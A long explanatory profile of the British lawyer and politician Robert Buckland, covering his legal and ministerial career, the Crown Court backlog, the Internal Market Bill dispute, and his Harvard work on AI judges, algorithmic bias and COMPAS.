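# Robert Buckland: barrister, Lord Chancellor and Harvard fellow on AI and the courts

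## How did Robert Buckland rise from criminal barrister to Solicitor General?

Sir Robert Buckland is a British lawyer and Conservative politician who represented South Swindon, in the south-west of England, in Parliament from 2010 to 2024. Before that he was a criminal barrister in Wales. He later sat in the Cabinet as Lord Chancellor and as Welsh Secretary, and then, as a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wrote two papers (2023 and 2025) on artificial intelligence in the justice system. Academics had been writing about AI judges for some years by then, but Buckland's views drew attention largely because he had prosecuted and defended in the criminal courts, sat in them as a judge, and spent two years as the minister responsible for them.

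In England and Wales, a barrister is a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court. Most are self-employed and share premises, called "chambers", with other barristers. Solicitors, the other branch of the profession, deal with clients day to day and bring in a barrister when a case needs one. A barrister of high standing may become King's Counsel (KC), a senior rank called Queen's Counsel (QC) until Elizabeth II died in 2022. Lawyers call this "taking silk", after the silk gown that KCs wear. A Recorder is a practising lawyer who sits part-time as a judge. Buckland sat in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases, usually with a jury.

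The Solicitor General is a minister who deputises for the Attorney General, and together these "law officers" advise the government on the law. Despite the title, the Solicitor General need not be a solicitor, and Buckland was not one. The Lord Chancellor is a separate minister who has a statutory duty to protect the independence of judges and nowadays also serves as Justice Secretary.

### Practice in south Wales

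Buckland comes from Llanelli, on the south Wales coast. He graduated in law from Durham in 1990 and won an advocacy prize at the Inns of Court School of Law, where barristers then trained. The Inner Temple, one of the four societies that admit barristers, called him to the bar in October 1991, according to the government's biography, *The Rt Hon Robert Buckland KC*. He returned to south Wales and practised criminal law from about 1992 until his election to Parliament in 2010, first from chambers in Swansea and later from Apex Chambers in Cardiff.

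Buckland both prosecuted and defended as a criminal barrister. According to *Sir Robert Buckland KC*, the profile from his present chambers, Foundry Chambers, he specialised in drugs offences, the proceeds of crime and child sexual abuse. He took junior prosecution roles in cases ranging from murder to conspiracy to defraud, and reached the top grade on the Crown Prosecution Service's scale for outside barristers. As a defence barrister, he often led in large drugs conspiracy cases. The profile focuses on his prosecution work, but Buckland emphasised legal aid, the public money that pays lawyers for people who cannot afford them. Taylor's *The office of solicitor general*, in the Solicitors Journal, quotes a Human Rights Day speech in which he described his practice as "predominantly criminal legal aid". He told Taylor that he had once gone on strike with colleagues over legal aid cuts. The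 two accounts are compatible, since self-employed barristers commonly switch between prosecuting and defending.

### Sitting as a Recorder

In 2009 Buckland became a Recorder on the Midland Circuit, the group of courts covering the English Midlands. A Recorder does the same job as a full-time judge, but for only a few weeks a year. In a Crown Court trial, the judge rules on what evidence the jury may hear, explains the law to them, keeps the hearing moving and passes sentence if the jury finds the defendant guilty.

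Buckland's fullest published description of this work is in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, his 2023 Harvard paper. He calls judging "a lonely calling" and describes the sense of isolation that sets in once the judge has gone into chambers (the judge's private room) and shut the door. Judges in countries like Britain are independent of ministers and of one another, so a Recorder may discuss a problem with a colleague but must decide alone. "It is your court, and you call the shots," he writes, adding that the responsibility can weigh very heavily.

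In a jury trial, the judge also has to look after the jurors' welfare and guide them on the law. Buckland thinks this takes energy and a gift for communication as much as legal learning. He also writes of the "myriad of small decisions" that keep justice running well. He does not list them, but they might include when to let a distressed witness stop for ten minutes or whether to send a tired jury home for the night. Few of these decisions would appear in a written judgment or court statistics, so such records give an incomplete picture of what judges do.

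At the end of Buckland's training course, Lord Judge, then Lord Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, told the new Recorders not to lose sight of their humanity, meaning their experience as human beings as opposed to their training as lawyers. Buckland included the remark near the start of his Harvard paper, and his later argument about human judgement relies on it.

This is one man's recollection, and some of it describes other people's lives. Only full-time judges leave their old profession behind and find their friendships at the bar changed for good, and Buckland never became a full-time judge.

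Sources differ on how long Buckland sat as a Recorder. Foundry Chambers gives the dates as 2009 to 2019, but according to his own website he served until he joined the government in 2014. Both could be right if he kept the appointment for some years after he stopped hearing cases. If he stopped in 2014, he sat occasionally for about five years, and was also an MP for most of that time.

### From a three-vote win to Westminster

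Buckland started in politics before law. He managed a constituency campaign at the 1987 general election, when he was 18. In 1993 he won a county council seat in his home area, beating the Labour candidate by three votes, according to the biography in *M-RCBG Senior Fellow-Led Study Group*, Harvard Kennedy School's notice for a talk he gave there.

South Wales was a hard place for a Conservative to win, and Buckland spent the next twelve years losing elections. His worst defeat came in February 1995 at a by-election in Islwyn, the seat that the former Labour leader Neil Kinnock had just given up. Buckland, then a 26-year-old barrister, took 913 of some 23,000 votes, under 4% and too few to get back the deposit that every candidate pays. Heath (1995) reported in the Independent article *Cavalry rides into Wales too late to save deposit* that none of the six Conservative MPs in Wales had come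 to the party's last press conference. "There are ebbs and flows in politics," Buckland told reporters. He also lost in Preseli Pembrokeshire in 1997 and stood unsuccessfully for the European Parliament.

In 2005 he stood across the border in South Swindon and lost to Labour's Anne Snelgrove by 1,353 votes. He beat her in 2010 with 19,687 votes, a share of 41.8% and a majority of 3,544, according to the official result in UK Parliament's *South Swindon*. The seat was never safe. His share rose to 46.2% in 2015 and 48.4% in 2017, but his majority fell from 5,785 to 2,464 between those two elections because the runner-up gained more votes than he did.

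As a backbencher, Buckland continued to work on legal issues. He served on the Justice Committee from July 2010 to February 2013 and again for a few months in 2014, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, the official record of his posts. This committee of MPs examines the work of the Ministry of Justice, which he later ran. Its inquiries in his time included one on the family courts and another on the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. In February 2013 he joined the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses. Outside the committees, he campaigned on autism and special educational needs, and for changes to the law on stalking and domestic abuse.

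Buckland's work on standards was the closest his committee work came to judging. He joined the Committee on Standards and Privileges in December 2012. The Commons split it in two a month later, and he sat on both successors. The Standards Committee examines complaints about MPs' conduct and recommends penalties. In a May 2014 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House* (2014), he told the Commons that it was "not the most pleasant task to have to adjudicate on fellow Members", but that the breach before them was egregious and called for a serious sanction.

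### The 2011 misconduct finding

Prime Minister David Cameron appointed Buckland Solicitor General on 15 July 2014. Buckland became a Queen's Counsel (QC) when he joined the government, according to the Law Gazette. Within a week, newspapers published an unfavourable story about him.

In 2008 Buckland was a governor of Ridgeway School, near Swindon. While investigating a racist attack on a pupil, he asked Robin Shellard, the barrister for one of the accused, for papers from the criminal case. Buckland was not entitled to see them, but Shellard handed them over. In May 2011 a disciplinary tribunal under the Council of the Inns of Court found both men guilty of professional misconduct. It imposed no penalty but ordered each to pay £292.50 towards the costs of the hearing, according to the Law Gazette.

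The Attorney General's office replied that the breach was minor. A spokesman said Buckland had not been suspended or fined and had continued to practise and sit as a Recorder. According to BBC News' *Law minister Robert Buckland was censured for code breach*, the spokesman added that the finding had come off the Bar's records after two years, so Buckland had no duty to declare it when Cameron appointed him. ITV News' *Embarrassment for Swindon South's Conservative MP* (2014) quotes Buckland's defence that he had made a "genuine attempt to establish facts at the school". The pupil's mother thought he should resign.

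Emily Thornberry, Labour's shadow attorney general, called the appointment "an insult to lawyers" and said Buckland lacked judgement. The official reply was that he had not broken any rule by keeping quiet about the tribunal's ruling, which seems sound. "Minor" is also a fair word for a breach that drew no penalty, though the statement came from the department he had just joined. But the reply did not address Thornberry's broader question of whether a law officer, whose advice may be unwelcome to a prime minister, should volunteer such a ruling whatever the rules require. It also counts against Buckland that he had been a barrister for about 17 years when he asked for the papers, and that he began judging other MPs' conduct 19 months after the tribunal had ruled on his own. Cameron kept him in the post, as did Theresa May after succeeding Cameron in 2016.

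### What he did as Solicitor General

Buckland held the post for nearly five years, until 9 May 2019. He later drew on this experience in *UK government law officers*, a short guide for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. He writes that law officers are in effect employed lawyers with one client, the government. They cannot judge a policy, but they can judge its legal risks and look for a lawful way to do what ministers want. He warns that a law officer who acts too much like a lawyer may ignore the political context of the advice, but he sees a greater danger in one who acts too much like a politician and may bend the advice to suit colleagues.

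Since the Law Officers Act 1997, the Attorney General and the Solicitor General have each been able to do all of the other's work, but in practice they divide it. Jeremy Wright, the Attorney General for much of Buckland's time as Solicitor General, took national security and many of the best-known public cases, including the government's Supreme Court case over its power to begin leaving the European Union. Buckland took a large share of the domestic work, which covered crime, sentencing and legislation going through Parliament. The law officers also oversee the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office. They allocate money to both bodies, set their general direction and answer for them in the Commons, but do not run them day to day.

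The unduly lenient sentence scheme kept Buckland in court as Solicitor General. Anyone has 28 days to ask the law officers to review a Crown Court sentence for certain offences. If the Attorney General or Solicitor General thinks the sentence is too low, either can refer it to the Court of Appeal. The court may increase it if it finds it "unduly lenient", according to the Sentencing Academy's *Attorney General References Explainer* (2022). In 2017 the law officers referred 173 sentences and 137 offenders had theirs increased, according to the government's press release *More victims and their families get justice*. Foundry Chambers says Buckland reviewed thousands of sentences while in office and argued more than 40 of the cases himself.

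One of them concerned Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who had performed needless operations on patients after exaggerating or inventing their risk of cancer. In April 2017 a jury at Nottingham Crown Court convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding, and the trial judge gave him 15 years. Buckland argued for a longer sentence, and the Court of Appeal raised it to 20 years, as the government announced in *Butchering breast surgeon has sentence increased by 5 years*.

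The following year he argued the case of Josephine Iyamu, a Londoner who had arranged for five women to travel from Nigeria to Germany and be exploited there as prostitutes. She was the first person convicted under the Modern Slavery Act of trafficking outside the United Kingdom. The judges increased her sentence to 18 years, according to the release *First ever convicted cross-border sex-trafficker has sentence increased*.

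These references gave him an unusual view of judging. A Recorder sees mainly his own cases, whereas the Solicitor General sees sentences that someone has found shocking and has to decide whether the judge made an error or merely chose a sentence at the low end of what the law allows. Few people are likely to have had more practice at telling a court that another judge had made a mistake. But the scheme covers only sentences that look too lenient, and a defendant who thinks a sentence too harsh has to bring his own appeal.

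Buckland also worked outside criminal law, leading for the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice in the dispute with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. In May 2019 he left the post of Solicitor General to become minister of state for prisons and probation at the Ministry of Justice. Eleven weeks later he took charge of the department.

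## What did he do as Lord Chancellor and Welsh Secretary?

When Theresa May offered Buckland the job of prisons minister in May 2019, he told her he had been "in and out of prison for 30 years", then explained that he meant as a visiting barrister. He tells the story in *Robert Buckland*, the Institute for Government's long interview about his time as a minister. His predecessor, Rory Stewart, had promised to resign if ten troubled prisons did not improve. Buckland would not repeat the promise, but he continued the project to improve them and wanted other prisons to copy what worked. He also visited probation offices, because the department had just announced a reorganisation of the service and he did not want its officers to feel forgotten.

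On 24 July 2019 Boris Johnson, the new Prime Minister, made Buckland Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary. About a week later Buckland told The Times that some people accused of serious crimes should be able to stay anonymous, and gave the example of a reputable local businessman facing a fraud allegation. A government spokesman said this was not government policy, and Buckland's own ministry said it was not departmental policy either.

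### The Crown Court backlog

The Crown Court had 32,708 outstanding cases at the end of June 2019, less than four weeks before Buckland took over, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly, England and Wales, April to June 2019* (2019). At the end of September 2021, two weeks after he left, the ministry counted 59,928, an increase of about four-fifths. The courts changed their recording system between the two dates, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but the ministry's later revised figures show similar growth. About 23% of the cases outstanding at the end of September 2021 had been open for at least a year, compared with 7% two years earlier.

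Ministers tended to blame the pandemic for the court backlog. In a later Commons debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, one pointed out that the backlog had been about 40,000 just before the first lockdown, lower than the roughly 48,000 under Labour in February 2010. That is a fair comparison of levels, but it leaves out that the backlog was already growing before the pandemic. *Reducing the backlog in criminal courts* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, shows the backlog rising from 33,290 to 41,045 in the year to March 2020. It then rose to 60,692 by the end of June 2021. On these figures, a little over a quarter of the increase came before the pandemic could have had much effect.

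Funding decisions contributed considerably to the earlier rise. The ministry decides how many "sitting days" to fund, each being one day's work by one judge in court. For 2019-20 it funded 16% fewer in the Crown Court than the year before because it expected fewer new cases, but the number of new cases rose. The National Audit Office found that the ministry's modelling left very little contingency and had included a warning that extra police funding might increase demand. The ministry also expected to save money, particularly on legal aid.

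That financial year began in April 2019, so the cut predates Buckland's appointment as Lord Chancellor, but he defended it. Bob Neill, the Conservative chair of the Justice Committee, argued that a drop in new cases was the ideal time to clear old ones, and that not doing so was a political decision. "It certainly is not," Buckland replied, according to the Law Gazette. Neill then quoted a letter in which the senior presiding judge had called it a political decision. Buckland suggested she had meant only that the department, not the judges, had made the decision. This was a thin answer, because a department that chooses how many days to fund, partly to save money, is making a political choice in the ordinary sense of the word.

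The ministry added 850 days during the year, but the total was still 15% down. Lord Burnett, the Lord Chief Justice, then publicly asked Buckland to restore more. The ministry promised 4,700 extra days for 2020-21, which Scottish Legal News' *England* reported was only 200 more than it had indicated earlier that month. Burnett later described the effect of the cut in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Speech by the Lord Chief Justice* (2022). He said cases were taking longer, yet he had struggled to find enough work for some Crown Court judges, and even more to give Recorders their minimum number of days.

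### Courts in the pandemic

Burnett, not Buckland, stopped jury trials on 23 March 2020. Judges control which cases courts hear and when, while the Lord Chancellor supplies the money, buildings and staff. A working group chaired by the judiciary planned the restart, and trials resumed in four courts on 18 May. By the end of September, 78 venues were holding them.

Space was now the main problem. A jury trial needs room for twelve jurors, lawyers, witnesses and sometimes several defendants, and social distancing put many courtrooms out of use. HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts for the ministry, put up plastic screens and rebuilt docks. It also opened temporary "Nightingale" courtrooms in places such as theatres and conference centres. There were 72 by July 2021, of which 38 took Crown Court work. The agency estimated that without them the backlog would have been 4,470 cases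 higher by the end of April 2021, a useful difference but small beside the overall rise. The Criminal Bar Association argues in its *CBA Submission to PAC* (2024) that lawyers had advised opening 60 extra rooms for criminal cases and that the government never had more than 38. It blames the sitting-day cut for most of the backlog's growth before the pandemic and the pandemic for most of the growth after it.

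Another scheme lengthened the court day and split it into two shorter sessions. In a pilot at seven courts, courtrooms using the scheme finished 3.5 trials a week, compared with 2.5 elsewhere. But each session used a full judicial sitting day, and lawyers' organisations objected that the hours would discriminate against people with caring responsibilities. In July 2021 the ministry let local judges decide whether to use the scheme, and the agency cut its forecast of days gained from 1,500 to 318.

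Remote hearings spread much faster. In 2019 Buckland had told the Justice Committee that he did not want virtual courts "the length and breadth of the country", and that people should not underestimate the solemnity of a courtroom, especially when witnesses give evidence. By May 2021 the Crown Court had held more than 130,000 hearings mainly by video. Judges and lawyers told the National Audit Office that these worked well for administrative business, but they worried about the effect on outcomes and on how people in court dealt with one another. The auditors also found that the ministry and the agency had been slow to collect evidence on vulnerable users, and had no data to check whether remote hearings had disadvantaged ethnic minorities. Using technology daily before knowing whom it disadvantages is understandable in an emergency, but it is a poor model when there is time to plan.

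The court backlog left people waiting longer for their cases to be resolved. The number of sexual offence trial cases over a year old rose from 246 to 1,316 between March 2020 and June 2021. Over the same 15 months, the number of people in custody awaiting trial or sentence rose by 27%, while the prison population as a whole fell. From September 2020 the government temporarily let courts hold defendants in the most serious cases for up to 238 days before trial instead of 182.

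In April 2021 Buckland lifted the limit on Crown Court sitting days for the coming year, but the Treasury did not agree to pay for 33 more Nightingale courtrooms. By 2022 Burnett thought the main shortages were of judges and lawyers. He attributed these partly to a decade in which work declined and legal aid fees were frozen or lagged behind inflation.

The pandemic would have left any Lord Chancellor with a large court backlog. The case against Buckland's department is that the courts entered it with nearly 8,000 more outstanding cases than a year before, even though judges were available to hear more. The backlog persisted after restrictions ended and stood at 80,829 in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). A shortage of funded sitting days cannot explain all of it, because sitting days rose by 29% between 2019 and 2024 while completed cases rose by only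 17%, according to *Productivity in the Crown Court*.

### Sentencing and prisons

Johnson had campaigned on tougher sentencing and wanted results within his first 100 days. Civil servants produced a 110-page review in about a month. At the time, most offenders serving a fixed term left prison at the halfway point and spent the rest under supervision in the community. Buckland moved the release point to two-thirds for serious sexual and violent offenders, starting with those sentenced to seven years or more. A man given nine years would serve six in prison instead of four and a half. Buckland made the change through secondary legislation, which does not need a full Act of Parliament. He also widened the unduly lenient sentence scheme, which he had used often as Solicitor General, to cover more offences.

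Longer terms eventually require more cells. The man in the example takes up no extra space until he has served four and a half years, so much of the cost of the policy fell to Buckland's successors. Johnson's government planned 10,000 new prison places. In January 2020 Buckland said he wanted a new prison in Wales, although ministers had recently dropped a plan for one in Port Talbot and researchers at Cardiff University had found that Wales already had the highest imprisonment rate in western Europe. In 2021 the ministry estimated that its more ambitious plan for clearing the court backlog would need over 4,000 places by the end of 2023, on top of those the Treasury had agreed to fund.

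Covid-19 forced Buckland into a harsher decision, to keep prisoners in their cells for up to 23 hours a day, which cut them off from education, rehabilitation and their families. Proctor reported in *Robert Buckland interview* that one government model had projected up to 2,700 deaths without the restrictions. Infection rates in prisons stayed fairly low, which supports the decision but does not show that the restrictions had to last as long as they did. The harm to prisoners' mental health is also much harder to measure than infections.

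His less noticed work included taking the no-fault divorce bill through to law and starting a call for evidence on neurodiversity (conditions such as autism) in the justice system. He told the Institute for Government that he had chosen Charlie Taylor as chief inspector of prisons because Taylor understood the subject. He also thought his ministry had spent years cowering before the Home Office, and set out to change that with Priti Patel, the Home Secretary.

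### The oath and the Internal Market Bill

Under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, a new Lord Chancellor swears to respect the rule of law, defend the independence of the judiciary and see that the courts have the resources they need. Other ministers take no such oath. The promise about resources is relevant to sitting days. The promise to respect the rule of law became the subject of a much more heated argument in September 2020.

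The treaty under which Britain left the European Union included a protocol that kept Northern Ireland in line with some EU rules to avoid a hard border with the Irish Republic. The government feared that the protocol would disrupt trade between Northern Ireland and Great Britain if talks on the details failed. Its Internal Market Bill gave ministers power to override parts of the protocol. On 8 September Brandon Lewis, the Northern Ireland Secretary, admitted to the Commons that the bill would break international law in a "very specific and limited way". Sir Jonathan Jones, head of the Government Legal Department, resigned that day.

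Buckland called the bill an "insurance policy" that he hoped ministers would never need, speaking on the BBC's Andrew Marr Show the following Sunday. Asked repeatedly whether he would resign, he said he would if he saw the rule of law broken "in a way that I find unacceptable", the Law Gazette reported. Marr reminded him that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state may not use its own laws as an excuse for failing to keep a treaty. Buckland answered that Parliament was sovereign and that the government would try to resolve any conflict as soon as it could. Both statements about the law are correct. Parliament can pass a law that contradicts a treaty, but the country will still have broken the treaty.

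Lord Falconer, a former Lord Chancellor who was then Labour's shadow attorney general, said there was no hope for the rule of law in the government if this was Buckland's idea of honourable behaviour, according to PoliticsHome's *Robert Buckland Says He Won't Resign From The Cabinet*. Criticism from his own side was probably harder to dismiss. Sir Geoffrey Cox, Johnson's Attorney General until February, wrote that no minister should sign a treaty "with his fingers crossed behind his back". On 16 September Lord Keen, the government's law officer for Scotland, also resigned. Ministers then agreed they would need a Commons vote before using the powers.

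Buckland gave his fullest defence to the House of Lords Constitution Committee on 14 October, in evidence published as *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). He said ministers would use the powers only if the EU acted in bad faith, and that the government also had to protect the peace settlement in Northern Ireland. He argued that his critics were confusing a dispute about policy with one about the rule of law. He regretted the two resignations but did not feel bound by them. He described himself as a "very activist Lord Chancellor" on the issue but did not reveal what he had said to colleagues in private.

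Lord Wallace asked why the bad-faith condition appeared on a government website and not in the bill. Buckland replied that putting it in the bill would invite lawsuits, leaving British courts to interpret a treaty without the EU taking part. That is a practical reason, but it meant that a later minister could drop the limit he relied on, which was only a statement of intent. He had also conceded at the start that bringing the clauses into force would itself create "a conflict, a breach if you like". If so, the insurance comparison fails, since taking out a policy does not normally break a promise. The European Commission had already begun legal action, arguing that the bill itself breached the duty of good faith.

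In November the Lords voted to remove the clauses. In December the two sides agreed how the protocol would work, and the government dropped the clauses for good. Smith's *'The damage is done'* reports that Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, still defended the clauses as a "fail safe mechanism", while Jones called the threat "utterly disreputable". In June 2021 Buckland told a conference at University College London that events had "vindicated" him, according to the Law Gazette. Events did bear out his prediction that ministers would never use the powers, but they do not settle whether a Lord Chancellor should have supported asking for them, and nobody has shown that the threat, rather than ordinary negotiation, produced the agreement.

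His decision to stay can be defended on other grounds, since a Lord Chancellor who resigns loses the chance to soften a bill from inside the government. Buckland said his work had improved this one, but the public could not check that claim, and his test for resigning depended entirely on what he found unacceptable.

### The Judicial Review and Courts Bill

At the same conference, Buckland argued that courts had sometimes strayed into politics. His example was a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed the publication of letters from the then Prince of Wales to ministers, despite a veto by the Attorney General. He thought the judges had frustrated the clear intention of Parliament. Sir Jonathan Jones, who had left government by then, replied in an article for the Institute for Government, *Robert Buckland's call for the courts to narrow their remit is misguided*. Jones found it "perhaps startling"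 for a Lord Chancellor to suggest that courts read too much into the rule of law.

The bill that followed in July 2021 was milder than the speech. It concerned judicial review, the procedure by which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. A court can quash an unlawful decision, which normally means treating it as if it had never had legal effect. The bill let judges delay the quashing or limit its effect to the future, and required them to do so in most cases unless they saw good reason not to. It also prevented most challenges to one kind of decision by the Upper Tribunal, a senior court for disputes such as immigration appeals. Parliament passed the Judicial Review and Courts Act in April 2022, after Buckland had left office. The Act gave judges the new powers, but the requirement to favour using them was removed after opposition in the Lords. The judicial review provisions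 took effect that July.

A less famous clause allowed automatic online convictions. A person accused of a minor offence that cannot lead to prison could plead guilty on a website and agree to be convicted by computer and given a fixed penalty, without a magistrate looking at the case. In the Single Justice Procedure, which Buckland later assessed at Harvard, one magistrate still decides minor cases on paper. The government's first candidates for automatic conviction were offences such as fishing without a licence and travelling by train without a ticket. The software would exercise no judgement, since the penalty is the same for everyone, and the accused could always choose an ordinary hearing. The risk is that someone with a good defence pleads guilty because it is quick. Parliament kept the clause, but ministers had to make regulations bringing the procedure into force and naming the offences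 before it could be used.

### Dismissal, the Welsh Office and defeat

On the morning of 15 September 2021, Buckland was telling a Lords committee about his ministry's work. He recalled in *Now I'm a backbencher, I'm free to speak my mind* that he received a text during Prime Minister's Questions saying Johnson wished to see him, and that he was out of the Cabinet by two o'clock. Dominic Raab replaced him. Buckland received a knighthood in the New Year Honours, and the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg called it a "consolation prize" in the Law Gazette.

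He returned to the Cabinet as Welsh Secretary on 7 July 2022, after dozens of ministers had resigned to force Johnson out and as Johnson was about to announce his own departure. The Welsh Secretary represents Wales in the British government and deals with the devolved government in Cardiff, which runs services such as health and schools. In the contest to succeed Johnson, Buckland first backed Rishi Sunak, then switched to Liz Truss in August after disagreeing with Sunak about a proposed British Bill of Rights. Truss kept him on. After Elizabeth II died, he took part in the ceremonies in Wales, including the proclamation of Charles III at Cardiff Castle. That autumn he joined other Cabinet ministers in saying publicly that benefits should rise with inflation, which Truss had not yet committed to. He left on 25 October, the day Sunak became Prime Minister, after less than four months in the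 post.

As a backbencher, Buckland returned to autism, a cause from his early years in Parliament. In 2023 the government asked him to review how more autistic people could find and keep work. His report, published in February 2024, found that only about three in ten autistic people of working age had a job. Most of its recommendations were for employers. In November 2023 he was elected unopposed as chair of the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee, three years after defending a bill to override the Northern Ireland protocol. He also took up his Harvard fellowship while still an MP.

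Buckland had his best result in South Swindon in December 2019, when he won 52.3% of the vote and a majority of 6,625. He lost the seat to Labour's Heidi Alexander at the July 2024 general election, and was the first sitting Conservative to lose that night.

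## What did he conclude at Harvard about AI and human judges?

Buckland chose AI in the justice system as a research topic in early 2022, a few months after Johnson dismissed him and before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He researched it as a senior fellow at the Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School. Each senior fellow has a Harvard faculty sponsor, does a research project and runs study groups for students, according to Harvard University's *M-RCBG welcomes new senior fellows*. Buckland's supervisor was Sharad Goel, a professor of public policy. Harvard Kennedy School listed his project as the "Covid Rush", AI, digital courts and their effect on international standards of justice. He led a study group on 27 April 2023, published his first paper that November, and was still a fellow when his second came out in May 2025.

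As Lord Chancellor, he had overseen part of that rush. Six days before the study group, in *Robert Buckland Lecture to Swindon Philosophical Society* (2023), he recalled that remote hearings in England and Wales had risen from about 500 a week to more than 20,000. He worried that research into making AI more capable was advancing faster than research into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He admitted that he had asked many questions he could not yet answer.

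His later posts have kept him in the field. By October 2025 he was a visiting professor in practice at the law school of the London School of Economics (LSE). He is also senior counsel and head of policy at the law firm Payne Hicks Beach, where he has worked on the rules for using AI. He belongs to the policy unit at DAC Beachcroft, a law firm whose insurance clients use AI to help assess claims. LSE's *Sir Robert Buckland* lists these posts alongside his practice at Foundry Chambers and his 2025 Church of England post as Third Church Estates Commissioner. His work at the law firms shows him how lawyers use AI, though the firms also stand to gain from it.

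### Applying a rule and judging a case

The 2023 paper is mainly about two uses of AI. The first is to give research, a prediction or a recommendation to a human judge, who then decides the case, and the second is to replace the judge. Buckland largely set aside a third use, court administration, though he noted that even the choice of judge can affect the result of a case.

His main example of an aid was COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For AI judges, he cited a 2019 press report that Estonia was exploring "robot judges" for claims under €7,000. Estonia's justice ministry had denied this in 2022, in a statement headed *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. Buckland thought that AI judges were "probably inevitable" and that it was therefore urgent to find their weaknesses.

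Buckland borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Immanuel Kant to explain what a machine might lack. A determinative judgement applies a settled rule, such as when a court finds that a driver doing 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone was speeding. In a reflective judgement, a person starts from a particular situation and works out what it calls for, as when their loyalties conflict. Buckland wanted a range of responses to such cases within an ethical framework, rather than the same answer from everyone.

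Buckland used the Judgment of Solomon as an illustration. Two women each claimed to be a child's mother, and the king proposed to cut the child in half. One agreed, but Solomon knew the other was the mother because she begged him to give the child to her rival. Buckland called this an assessment of credibility that relied on a shared understanding of human emotions.

He thought discriminative AI, which sorts things into categories as a spam filter does, could handle determinative judgements well. Generative AI, which produces new text or images resembling its training data, interested him more, but he left open how it would affect the judge's role.

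The Solomon story supports him less than it seems to. Solomon relied on the generalisation that a mother will give up her child to save its life, which a program could learn from enough examples of human behaviour. Solomon's test could also have failed, since a kind impostor might have offered to give up the child too.

Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology whose advice Buckland has acknowledged, goes much further. He argues that judgement is the process people use to manage uncertainty, so asking whether a machine has it is like asking whether a submarine can swim. He thinks the important question is whether machines can handle uncertainty, and that they plainly can, because they draw on far more data than one person's experience provides. He accepts that criminal law might be different, but only because society may value human involvement for its own sake, as Rose reported in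 *Susskind* (2026).

Susskind's argument is strongest when a question has a factual answer. If a program identified lying witnesses more reliably than judges did, its lack of human intuition would be a poor reason to reject it. The argument is weaker for sentencing, because nobody can check whether 15 or 20 years was the correct sentence for Ian Paterson, the surgeon whose case Buckland took to the Court of Appeal. Who makes a decision and how they make it matter more when there is no independent answer to check it against.

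Buckland has tended to see sentencing as less dependent on human judgment than assessing witnesses. In Swindon he described sentencing as applying law and guidance, and weighing up a witness as the human task. In November 2024 he compared sentencing to "a decision tree" that software could help busy judges work through, according to Harvard Law Today's *Justice is not justice if it is a desiccated calculating machine*. Sentencing guidelines do impose a sequence of steps, but Buckland has succeeded in getting sentences increased, which shows how much room the guidelines leave for disagreement.

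Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, defends human judging on grounds closer to Buckland's. He argues that AI cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies", that a judge's moral and emotional response is part of the job, and that people will be less willing to accept defeat when a machine decides the case (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, 2026).

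Empathy is an uneven safeguard, however. Buckland's 2023 paper cites research on American asylum cases in which one judge accepted 5% of Colombian applicants and another 88%. On public acceptance, he relied on a study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) found that people think human judges are fairer, but that much of the gap closed when people had a chance to speak and could interpret the AI's decision. Sumption may be right that people now prefer human judges, but that preference can change.

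### Four sources of bias

Buckland took seriously the argument that AI could be fairer than people. He cited the "hungry judge" study, in which judges gave more lenient decisions after a meal. That study is weaker than its fame suggests. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the cases were not heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers, who won parole less often, tended to be heard last before a break. The asylum figures are better evidence that human judges are inconsistent. But Buckland argued that AI has biases of its own, which come from four sources.

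One is the data that AI systems learn from. Many rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples and uses them to predict new ones. Buckland imagined a program that learns to decide asylum claims from old cases, in a country whose judges were biased against applicants from Chad. Suppose that 60 of every 100 Chadian applicants had good claims but the judges accepted only 40. The program's examples record what the judges decided, not who was in danger, so it scores best by wrongly refusing the other 20 as well. Its refusals then become part of the data for the next version. Such a program could close the gap between the 5% judge and the 88% judge and still consistently refuse good claims.

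Removing nationality from the data might not help, because other details, such as an applicant's language, can stand in for it. Buckland also argued on principle that courts should judge people on their own conduct, not on correlations with people who resemble them.

His real example was COMPAS, a program that labels defendants by their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled white people high-risk half as often as people of colour. Part of the dispute that followed was about what fairness means. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and in both groups 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 10% of those labelled low-risk. Each label then means the same in both groups. But if 50 people in group A reoffend and only 20 in group B, the program must label 80 people high-risk in group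 A and 20 in group B. Among people who never reoffend, it wrongly labels high-risk 64% in group A (32 of 50) and 10% in group B (8 of 80).

Better programming cannot remove that conflict while the reoffending rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Buckland wrote that the COMPAS programmers had leaned towards labels that mean the same for everyone, and that the case for equal error rates was just as strong. He also cited a study that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI released in 2020. The study is evidence of how training data can distort a model's output, but it does not show how biased today's models are.

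Bias can also enter when programmers turn law into code. Even with a speed limit, they must decide things such as whether a driver who hovers around the limit has committed one offence or ten. In an experiment Buckland cited, programmers automated the same speed limits, but their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same data.

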